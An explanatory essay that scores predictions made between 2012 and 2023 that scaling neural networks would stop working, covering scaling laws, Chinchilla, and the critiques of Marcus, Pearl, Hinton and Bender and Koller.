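# Predictions from 2012 to 2023 that scaling neural networks would stop working, and how they turned out

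## What scaling means and how a prediction about it can be scored

Scaling means improving a neural network by increasing its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. It has been one of the main sources of progress in artificial intelligence since 2012, and for most of that time capable people inside and outside the field have predicted that it would soon stop working. Whether they were right depends a good deal on exactly what they said would stop.

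A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, called parameters, adds up the results and uses the total to compute a number for the next layer. The last layer outputs numbers such as a probability for each possible label. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training repeats three steps: the network produces an answer for an example, a loss function measures how bad the answer was, and a learning algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. Researchers then test the network on examples they held back, since a network can do well on familiar examples simply by memorising them.

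The standard early example of scaling is the image classifier of 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the journal version of their original paper. They trained a network with 60 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. For 17 per cent of the test pictures, the right class was missing from the network's five best guesses, a considerably lower error rate than that of earlier systems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the basic methods had existed since the 1980s. They became effective in the 2010s because datasets had grown and graphics processors could do the arithmetic in parallel.

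Language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, were scaled much further. OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). A rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, at six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, that is six times 175 billion times 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

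OpenAI did not publish a parameter count with GPT-4 in 2023, so from then on training compute is the more usable measure of scale, though for closed models it is usually an outsider's estimate. *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, as the first above 10²⁶. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. But Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, has put most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 below 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The strongest models of late 2026 are therefore not necessarily the ones with the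 most training compute, which makes it harder to establish what caused their gains.

### Loss, and how slowly it falls

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts each token in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. The overall loss is the average of this value over every token in a large body of text. A perfect predictor would score zero. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

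Kaplan and colleagues trained a large number of language models, the biggest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss followed a power law. With training compute C, sensibly divided between model size and data, the loss L was

L = (K / C)^0.050

where K is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Multiply the compute by ten and the loss shrinks by a factor of 10^−0.05, which is 0.89. Ten times the compute, in other words, leaves 89 per cent of the loss. The model with a loss of 2 goes down to 1.78, and the typical probability of the right token goes up from 14 per cent to 17. The next tenfold increase costs ten times as much again and removes 11 per cent of a smaller number. To halve the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a millionfold.

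Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". Someone who complained in 2021 that each improvement required a larger increase in scale than the last was therefore restating the scaling law, and does not count as having predicted its failure. To contradict it, a critic had to say that the loss would fall more slowly than the curve predicted, or that further reductions in loss would stop producing useful improvements.

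"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also expected the loss curve to flatten eventually, because text is not fully predictable and the loss therefore cannot reach zero. The paper's own formulas contradicted each other at large enough scales. Under its recipe for allocating compute, the training data grew so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually drop below the lowest loss that much data could support. The paper estimated that this would happen at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (close to 10²⁴ operations, or about three times the compute used to train GPT-3) and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. It conjectured that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

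Two years later a group at DeepMind changed the recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with the floor written in:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains for an ideal predictor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The middle term is the penalty for a finite model and the last is the penalty for finite data. Enlarging the model without adding data, which is roughly what labs had been doing, shrinks only the first penalty. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 advice was to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The results differed partly because the 2020 experiments used mostly smaller models and one fixed training schedule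 for all of them.

DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The smaller model did better across a wide range of tests. A critic who said around 2021 that adding parameters was the wrong way to spend money therefore had a point about parameters, but not about scaling as a whole. The revision also largely removes the collision projected in 2020. If data grows at the faster rate, the older formulas give a data-limited loss that falls as compute to the power of about −0.048. This is nearly parallel to the main trend, so the two lines hardly converge.

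### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Everything so far concerns prediction error. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak scaling hypothesis" for the claim that loss on unseen data falls smoothly, as a power law, as training compute increases. The OpenAI and DeepMind groups worked on this assumption, and earlier measurements on images, speech and text had also suggested it. The hypothesis can be tested and could turn out to be false, but it is of limited interest on its own because people don't buy models for their loss.

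The strong hypothesis is that new abilities appear as the loss falls. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting text well enough requires understanding the world that produced it. In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued from history that, over seventy years, general methods with a lot of computing power kept beating systems that relied on human knowledge of the task. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) went further, suggesting that intelligence might be nothing more than simple units and learning algorithms at a scale then out of reach. Branwen had been partly skeptical until shortly before, because the curves for earlier models seemed to be starting to bend and anything past 100 billion parameters looked as if it might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its results showed no visible bend.

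Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the strong hypothesis specifies no ability and no date, so a model that learns arithmetic counts as a success, while one that doesn't can be called too small. They add that some sudden jumps may come from the choice of measure. Arithmetic scores that jump when only a perfect answer counts can rise smoothly when nearly right digits get credit. The objection mostly holds up, though Branwen, who asked "How do we predict what emerges when?" in 2020, did specify a test and a model size when he guessed that WinoGrande, a test of common sense, would be solved by ten trillion parameters. Vague predictions continued. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives OpenAI's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test, but gives little indication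 of which. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

Skeptics tended to make more specific predictions than enthusiasts, naming things that networks would not do. Specific predictions are easier to score and can be shown to be wrong, which probably makes the skeptics' record look worse than the enthusiasts'.

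A model with a lower loss than another can also be less capable. According to the figures Kaplan gives, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on a combined index of abilities (137 against 149). The loss describes a model after pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the further reward-based training that o3, a reasoning model, received. Anyone scoring a prediction about "performance" therefore has to establish, from its wording or context, whether it refers to loss or ability.

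### Four kinds of claim and one scoring rule

"Scaling will hit a wall" can mean several things. One is a plateau claim, which predicts that measured performance will stop improving, or almost stop, as models grow. Slow progress is not enough to confirm this claim, because the fair comparison is with the power law, which already predicts diminishing gains. Scores that level off near 100 per cent are not enough either, because the models may still be improving in ways the benchmark can no longer measure.

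Someone who makes a cost claim can accept the whole curve but predicts that money, chips, energy or data will run out before much further progress. The arithmetic above made this plausible, even though spending on the largest training runs went on to grow about 2.4-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Whether such a claim proves right usually depends on the amount its author thought nobody would pay.

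The boldest predictions are impossibility claims, meaning claims that a given kind of network cannot learn a stated ability at any size. One clear success refutes such a claim, but no number of failures can prove it, because a larger model might still succeed. The success must meet the claim's exact terms. If the critic said that a network alone could not do something, a success by a network with a calculator attached does not refute the claim.

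An insufficiency claim is a milder prediction that larger networks will help but will not reach some goal without a new ingredient. It is much harder to score because people may disagree about what the goal means, as they do with "human-level intelligence", and because almost any later improvement can be described as either the new ingredient or more scaling.

Scoring any prediction requires its exact wording, its date, the test that the wording implies, any deadline, the outcome and its date, and a verdict of right, partly right, wrong, still open, or too vague to score. If a sentence makes two claims, each gets its own verdict. The wording has to be the author's own because opponents tend to paraphrase a prediction into the version that is easiest to refute.

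A prediction that something won't happen, made without a deadline, is scored as wrong if the thing has happened by December 2026 and as open if it has not. This is hard on people who said "never", but nobody can yet know that they are right. A deadline can change the verdict. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's published figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of the measurement, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes.) If the figures are taken at face value, a forecaster who said in 2023 that this loss would barely move before the end of 2025 was roughly right, while one who said the same with no end date is now wrong. Famous failed predictions are also easier to find than forgotten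 sound ones, so a count of verdicts will tend to make scaling look more successful than it has been.

The same rule applies to predictions by scaling enthusiasts, such as the January 2020 conjecture about where the curve would end. The conjecture is tentatively worded and sets no deadline in years, but it can be tested by checking whether the loss of language models keeps falling beyond 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute, or ten times that if the full margin of error is allowed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about seven times the top of that range. Its loss was still lower than GPT-4's, at 0.876 against about 0.91. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, while the conjecture was about ordinary language, which leaves a little room for argument. The conjecture was wrong about where the curve would level off, but whether there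 is a floor at all is still an open question.

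## Theoretical arguments that neural networks could not learn to reason

Some critics thought that the design of neural networks put certain abilities out of reach at any size. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, made this case in *The New Yorker* on 25 November 2012, a few weeks after the ImageNet result. Marcus granted that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) was important and already practical, but called it "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that it lacked ways of representing causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and was "likely to face challenges" with abstract ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to". He added that it had no obvious way of making logical inferences and was a long way from integrating knowledge about what objects are and what they are for.

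In the excerpt that pbokelly (2012) posted from *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, Marcus's model of a better approach was Watson, the IBM machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining many techniques, from statistics to deductive reasoning. Six years later, Marcus reprinted most of the passage in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) and said he stood by it.

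Most of these sentences describe the networks of 2012 or make only tentative claims about later ones. But they were based on a theory that gave a reason to expect the problems to last.

### Variables, binding and the odd-number test

Marcus had published the theory in a 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. In the equation x = y + 2, y is a variable, a slot that any number can fill. Nautilus calls putting 5 into the slot binding, and adding 2 is an operation. Someone who understands the equation can apply it to a number they have never seen before, because the operation is the same whatever the slot contains. "Sibling" works in a similar way, since any two people are siblings if they share a parent. "Identical to" is simpler and can be written as the function f(x) = x. Marcus held that human thought depends on this kind of symbol manipulation and that the usual neural networks had nothing equivalent.

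In 1997 Marcus tested the point by training small three-layer networks to copy a number from input to output, an experiment he retells in *Deep Learning* (2018). Each number went in as binary digits, with one unit per digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. The networks trained only on even numbers. They learned to copy those, as well as even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14.

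Every even number ends in a binary 0, so the correct value for the last output unit was 0 throughout training. The learning algorithm adjusts the connections into each output unit according to that unit's own errors, and the last unit could reach zero error by always staying off. It did not benefit from what the other units had learned about copying. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference.

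Marcus concluded that such networks could fill in answers close to their training examples (interpolate) but could not extrapolate beyond the region those examples cover. Marcus called this region the "training space". On this view, a bigger dataset enlarges the region but never teaches the network the underlying rule. Marcus did allow that with infinite data there might be little need for any other technique.

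The odd-number test was arguably a little unfair. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fit the even numbers equally well, so a learner needs some built-in preference to choose between them. People seem to have one. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-old infants picked up an abstract pattern from two minutes of listening and recognised it in new words. The test shows that one sort of network lacked a useful preference, but not whether a different design or much more varied training could supply it.

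In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus predicted failure only for networks whose workings do not map onto variables and operations. Finding out whether a network is of this kind requires looking inside it. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined the inner workings of Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, using the same type of task as the infant study. The model received two sequences of three random tokens in the pattern ABA (or ABB), then the first two tokens of a third sequence, and had to finish it. It was right 95 per cent of the time, and familiar word associations could not have helped because the tokens were random.

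Llama is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In a transformer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token played the role of A in one and B in the other, transplanted internal activity from one run into the other, and recorded how the answer changed. They found that heads in the early layers mark each token with its role in the pattern, heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads fetch the token that fills that role. This process looks much like variables, an operation and binding, and Meta's engineers had not built any of it into the model.

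The result supports Marcus's view that abstract reasoning needs something like symbols, but it undercuts the expectation that people would have to build them in. It isn't an exact repeat of the 1997 test, because Llama had seen all of those tokens in training, while the last unit in the old networks had never had to switch on. However, Marcus reported in a footnote that training the old networks on odd numbers in a different context hadn't helped them, whereas Llama's experience with the tokens in other contexts evidently did help. The 2012 forecast that deep learning would struggle with "identical to" was right for several years, but it would be wrong as a claim about a permanent limit.

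### Ten limits, nine of them "thus far"

Marcus's January 2018 paper listed ten limits, and all the headings except the eighth contain the words "thus far". "Deep learning thus far is data hungry" is a statement about January 2018, so no later model can refute it. Other writers dropped that qualification. In December 2020, months after GPT-3, Tsimenidis's *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* restated Marcus's points as impossibilities. Tsimenidis wrote that extrapolation by machines was "impossible", that the phrase "John is father to Mary" was meaningless to a neural network, and that if anyone ever automated causal reasoning, it would not be with neural networks. The Llama result alone refutes the claim about extrapolation, so Tsimenidis's version has held up much worse than Marcus's.

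It is therefore fairer to ask whether each of the nine hedged limits still holds than whether Marcus was wrong. For one of them, data hunger, Marcus gave a precise test. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. From that definition, you can work out whether your best friend has a schmister, and that your parents probably don't, since a parent's sister is likely to be well over 21. In each case you apply the definition to a new person, recall or estimate the ages of that person's sisters, and check whether any fall between 10 and 21.

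A typical network of 2018 could not use the definition of "schmister", because it could change its behaviour only through training. It would have needed a large set of people labelled "has a schmister" or "has none", and it might then have learned some accidental feature of the set instead. Marcus wrote that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". Language models removed this obstacle in a way the paper did not anticipate. The definition is part of their input, and the attention heads can use it without any change to the parameters. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers gave the model invented words with their definitions and asked it to use each one in a sentence, which it generally did. This settles the question about definitions, but the complaint about data still applies, because GPT-3 had been trained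 on far more text than any child hears.

| Limit | Evidence Marcus gave in 2018 | Still true in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data hungry | People learn "schmister" from one definition | Half true: one definition is enough, but only after enormous pre-training |
| 2. Shallow, with little transfer | A game-playing network failed at *Breakout* when testers moved the paddle; distracting sentences cut the average accuracy of 16 reading systems from 75 to 36 per cent | Partly: one model can translate, write programs and explain tax rules, but success on one test may not carry over to a similar one |
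| 3. No natural way to handle hierarchy | Networks treated sentences as flat strings and failed early experiments on compositional generalisation | Mostly no: models write long computer programs, which are nested throughout |
| 4. Weak open-ended inference | Reading systems found answers stated in a passage but seldom combined sentences or used background knowledge | Mostly no: AI systems have proved open problems in mathematics |
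| 5. Not transparent | Parameters carry no labels that people can read | Yes: researchers can trace a rule like ABA, but not most of what a large model does |
| 6. Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried deep learning on questions like "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" | No: models pick up such knowledge from text |
| 7. Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary rise together, but growing taller doesn't teach words | Disputed |
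| 8. Presumes a stable world (no "thus far") | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Too vague to score: most statistical methods do better when conditions stay the same |
| 9. Approximate answers that nobody can fully trust | Networks mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Yes: deleting one harmless word can reverse an answer |
| 10. Difficult to engineer with | Developers could not guarantee that a system would work in new circumstances | Largely yes |

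Neural networks' reasoning about the physical world has improved more slowly than their proofs in mathematics might suggest. On *MechReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of 1,120 questions about how simple physical mechanisms behave, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60.9 per cent. Its accuracy was 20 to 75 percentage points lower on the most complex questions than on the simplest, depending on the type of question. OpenAI's o3, which is about a year older, scored 32.2 per cent, so the weakness remains but is shrinking fast.

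Other predictions in the 2018 paper were unhedged. Marcus wrote that problems of common sense "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for", which was wrong. Marcus also considered unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, particularly training a network to predict the next frame of a video. Marcus thought the approach useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Language models learn in the same way, except that they predict words instead of frames. The paper was right that such systems would still need a lot of data and be hard to interpret. It was wrong about inference, and this was probably its most serious mistake, because it dismissed the method that later produced most of the progress.

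An earlier talk, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (Marcus, 2016), helps to explain the mistake. It argued that a network learning to understand language would need examples of sentences paired with their meanings, which linguists would have to write at great expense, and that there are infinitely many sentences. This is a sound objection to supervised learning, but predicting the next word avoids it because the text itself supplies the right answer at every step. In December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Nautilus published Marcus's view that deep learning had "no obvious way of incorporating basic facts like 'dogs have noses'", and the suggestion that a machine meant to learn by reading Wikipedia should start from symbols.

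Marcus's claim about training space is too vague to score for language models. He argued that networks had no general solution to the problem of generalising outside their training space, and called this the main reason to look beyond deep learning. The boundary of that space is clear for binary numbers, but there is no independent way to draw it for a model trained on a large share of all public text. A defender of the claim can therefore always reply that whatever the model managed to do must have been inside the space, though this would be much less plausible if the model produced a new proof of an old conjecture.

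Marcus's overall conclusion was that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities. Whether he was right is still an open question. People disagree about whether any system has reached that goal, and some of the strongest results since then have come from hybrid systems that pair a neural network with a program interpreter or a proof checker.

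### Pearl's three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, also argued for the seventh limit. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he told Quanta Magazine in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). He described this as a mathematical fact.

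Pearl gave the mathematical argument in a January 2018 paper, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, which sorts questions into three ascending levels. Questions of association are about what one observation implies about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if somebody acted, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache. Pearl argued that information from one level alone can never answer questions from a higher one.

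An invented example shows why. Half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 80 to 90 per cent in mild cases and from 30 to 40 per cent in severe ones. Doctors give it to 20 per cent of the mild patients and 80 per cent of the severe ones. According to the hospital's records, 50 per cent of the treated patients recover and 70 per cent of the untreated, so the drug looks harmful. It looks that way only because the sickest people got it. Pearl writes the recorded figure as P(recovery | drug) and the effect of actually giving everyone the drug as P(recovery | do(drug)). To get the second from the first, one works out the recovery rate at each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is:

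P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

The same sum without the drug gives 0.55, so the drug helps. But this calculation is valid only if severity came first and influenced the doctors' choice. If the drug made mild cases severe, the raw comparison would be correct and the drug would be harmful. The hospital's records could be identical in both situations, so a million more patients would not settle the question, but a randomised trial or knowledge of how the disease works would. Counterfactuals are harder still, because even a trial can't show how a patient who took the drug would have done without it.

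Pearl concluded that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays on the level of association "regardless of how big the data". This is a strict impossibility claim, and it comes with a proof. In a popular version that anyone can check, Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie (2018) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that machine-learning programs of the day could not tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the other way round, and that no volume of data would give a machine the understanding that people have intuitively.

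Any current chatbot answers the rooster question correctly. The proof still holds, but it assumes that the data are passive observations of the world, whereas in text people also write down what causes what, what happened in experiments and what they wish they had done instead. When Mackenzie (2023) asked about ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl conceded that text in the training data might contain causal information, so "the ladder restrictions" no longer held.

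Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle about a firing squad. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. ChatGPT had to say whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. After some digressions about the dangers of shooting people and more prompting, it explained that the other rifleman's shot would have been enough to kill him. Pearl gave the answer an A+ but denied that the program had a causal model. He said "It won't generalize" and that it would have to start again from scratch on a problem with the same structure about, say, inoculations.

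Researchers could already test this new prediction with CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, using the same causal structures in many different stories. Some of the stories contain nonsense words, so that a model cannot rely on what it knows about the subject. GPT-4 answered 70 per cent of the original questions correctly, and 62 per cent of the counterfactual ones, where guessing would give about 50. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) tested two fairly small reasoning models on the full set. They scored 78 and 84 per cent alone, and 87 and 89 per cent after debating their answers with each other. By 2026 GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on was scoring 94.7 per cent on new questions from the same generator.

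That last figure comes from *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* by Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), who doubt that it shows causal reasoning. Many of CLadder's questions have shortcuts. A question about a treatment's effect, for example, often gives two probabilities, and comparing them yields the right answer. A random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, scored 87 per cent using surface features such as the first two numbers and the presence of certain phrases. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the part of each question that describes the causal structure, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the probabilities were missing as well, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still beat chance by 11 to 21 points. On one question, GPT-5.2 was always right until the researchers changed "hard-working"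 to "working", after which it was nearly always wrong.

They suspect that the models saw published CLadder questions in training and learned the generator's habits. Their own results are partial evidence against this. The easiest shortcut is in questions which say, for example, that talent and effort both help applicants get into elite colleges, and ask whether talent affects effort among those admitted. The correct answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not", and the random forest got every one right. GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 59 per cent right. A model that had learned the generator's habits should have found these questions the easiest. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81 to 95 per cent, which suggests that it worked out at least some of the answers.

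The strongest evidence for the sceptical reading comes from a second benchmark, CounterBench, which poses similar counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Nine OpenAI configurations, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 with reasoning, all scored between 48 and 53 per cent, where chance is 50. Clarke and colleagues take this as proof that success on CLadder doesn't transfer, and it may be. But it is odd that three years of models show no improvement, and the researchers asked for one-word answers, so the format may partly explain the scores.

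Pearl's 2018 argument was wrong about what machine learning could do, because it treated all training data as passive observation. The 2023 prediction that ChatGPT's causal answers would not generalise is still open, because the best test of it has so many shortcuts. Pearl's wider view has hardly changed. In January 2026, according to the machine transcript in StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), Pearl told the podcaster Sam Harris that language models summarise world models "authored by people like you and me" without discovering any from raw data, and that the mathematical limits were "not crossable by scaling up". Pearl's own hierarchy shows a gap in this argument. The limits on passive observation don't apply to a system that can run experiments, because it collects information about interventions directly. Pearl told Mackenzie much the same about programs that learn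 by playing games, and placed them at "level one and three-fourths".

Pearl also made one forecast with a rough date. Quanta Magazine reported in May 2018 that he expected people to be programming conceptual models of reality into machines in about ten years, so the forecast is not due until about 2028.

### Doubts from within machine learning

Researchers who built neural networks also had theoretical worries, the oldest of which came from statistics. A model with enough adjustable numbers can match every training example exactly, including the errors and coincidences, and should then do badly on anything new. This problem, called overfitting, gave people a reason to expect that enlarging a network would eventually make it worse. In December 2020, Tsimenidis still argued that a neural network would either fail on unusual cases or "overfit the training data and fail everywhere else".

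The 2012 image classifier already looked like an exception, with 50 parameters for every training picture. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a more general pattern, which they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, which is the textbook pattern. The error peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit all of its training data, then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. A common explanation is that a model of that size has only one way to fit the data, usually a contorted one, while a larger model has many, and training tends to settle on a smooth one. The rule Tsimenidis stated was therefore wrong in general, and published evidence already contradicted it at the time.

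Large language models mostly avoid overfitting for the simpler reason that they train on more tokens than they have parameters. GPT-3 had fewer parameters than training tokens, and Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter. If Clarke and colleagues are right about CLadder, though, models still overfit in a narrower sense, by learning the quirks of one benchmark instead of the skill it was meant to measure.

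Geoffrey Hinton's doubts attracted more attention because he had helped to create the 2012 classifier. In a 2017 paper with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst, which Marcus quotes, Hinton warned that convolutional networks might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so it can recognise a cat in the left corner as easily as one in the right. It has no similar built-in way to recognise a cat that is tilted, turned or further away. One remedy is to add copies of the detector for each variation. Ten steps each for tilt, turn and distance would require 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 copies, and every further kind of variation would multiply that number by ten. The alternative is to collect labelled pictures of all the combinations, and their number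 grows in the same way. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton proposed capsule networks, in which small groups of units would represent an object together with its position and orientation.

The weakness was real, but it mattered less than the 2017 paper expected. A year later, Nautilus reported, researchers found that standard image networks often failed on familiar objects in unusual positions, and one network mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Convolutional networks did lose their lead in the following years, although many products still use them. Transformers replaced them, rather than the capsules the paper expected, after researchers at Google showed in 2020 that the design works on pictures cut into small patches. A transformer has even less geometry built in than a convolutional network and makes up for it with more training data. The 2017 paper had warned that this remedy would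 require exponentially more data, but the amount needed turned out to be manageable.

In the same year, Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard learning algorithm for neural networks. The concern was again its dependence on labelled data, and Axios paraphrased him as saying that entirely new methods would probably be needed. The leading models of 2026 still use back-propagation, but most of their training data has no human labels, so Hinton was right that the dependence on labelled data had to end.

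## Theoretical arguments that predicting text could not lead to understanding

Training on raw text freed neural networks from human labels, but it also gave critics a new target. Someone could now accept that a network might learn a great deal and still object that text leaves out something a learner needs, in which case more text would not help. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made the best-known version of this objection. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system which learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning". (NLU is natural language understanding.)

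### Form, meaning and an octopus

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable in language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. It defines meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent for which a speaker uses it. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open a certain window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. The paper defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so its training includes expressions but no intents. Such a system is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese.

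On this view, the amount of text makes no difference, so this is strictly an impossibility claim. But it applies only to learning from text alone. Bender and Koller included this condition from the start, accepting that a system might learn some meaning from photographs, interaction with people, or reading tests with labelled answers.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the undersea cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and after listening for long enough it can predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it repeats something B used to say, "Cool idea, great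 job!", and A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, and Bender and Koller expect A to discover the deception at this point, if A survives long enough.

A second thought experiment leaves out the social side of language. A Java program has a precise meaning, which is the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. In the experiment, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a huge public store of software, without running any of it, and is then asked what a particular program will output. Bender and Koller called this test ridiculous and unfair to make the point that the training data contain the programs' text but not what the programs do when run.

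Colleagues pointed out that this argument overlooked unit tests, the short checks that programmers include in real code to test their own work. In a line such as assertEquals(8, add(3, 5)), the programmer specifies that the function "add" must return 8 when given 3 and 5. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition looks too strong, since working out what "add" does would already help a model predict the 8. Pearl's argument about causes had much the same gap.

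### The claim about meaning and the claims about performance

A model's behaviour may not be enough to show whether it grasps meaning in this sense. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could also infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who draws that inference every time will never have to give up the claim, so it is too vague to score.

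The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* defends Bender and Koller by treating the octopus as an illustration of what is missing from a model's input. It quotes Bender as saying that it was not really the issue whether the octopus could fool the person it was messaging. However, their paper also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and Koller said in an online discussion that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose such a system. Both are claims about performance, but neither comes with a specific test or deadline, and failure on any test would support them, so they are safe from refutation for a long time.

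OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported that about 80 people trying to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This test was too weak to settle whether predicting text could lead to understanding, because a reader of a finished article can't ask follow-up questions, as A, one of the islanders in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, can. Bender replied that human abilities surely extend well beyond writing journalistic prose.

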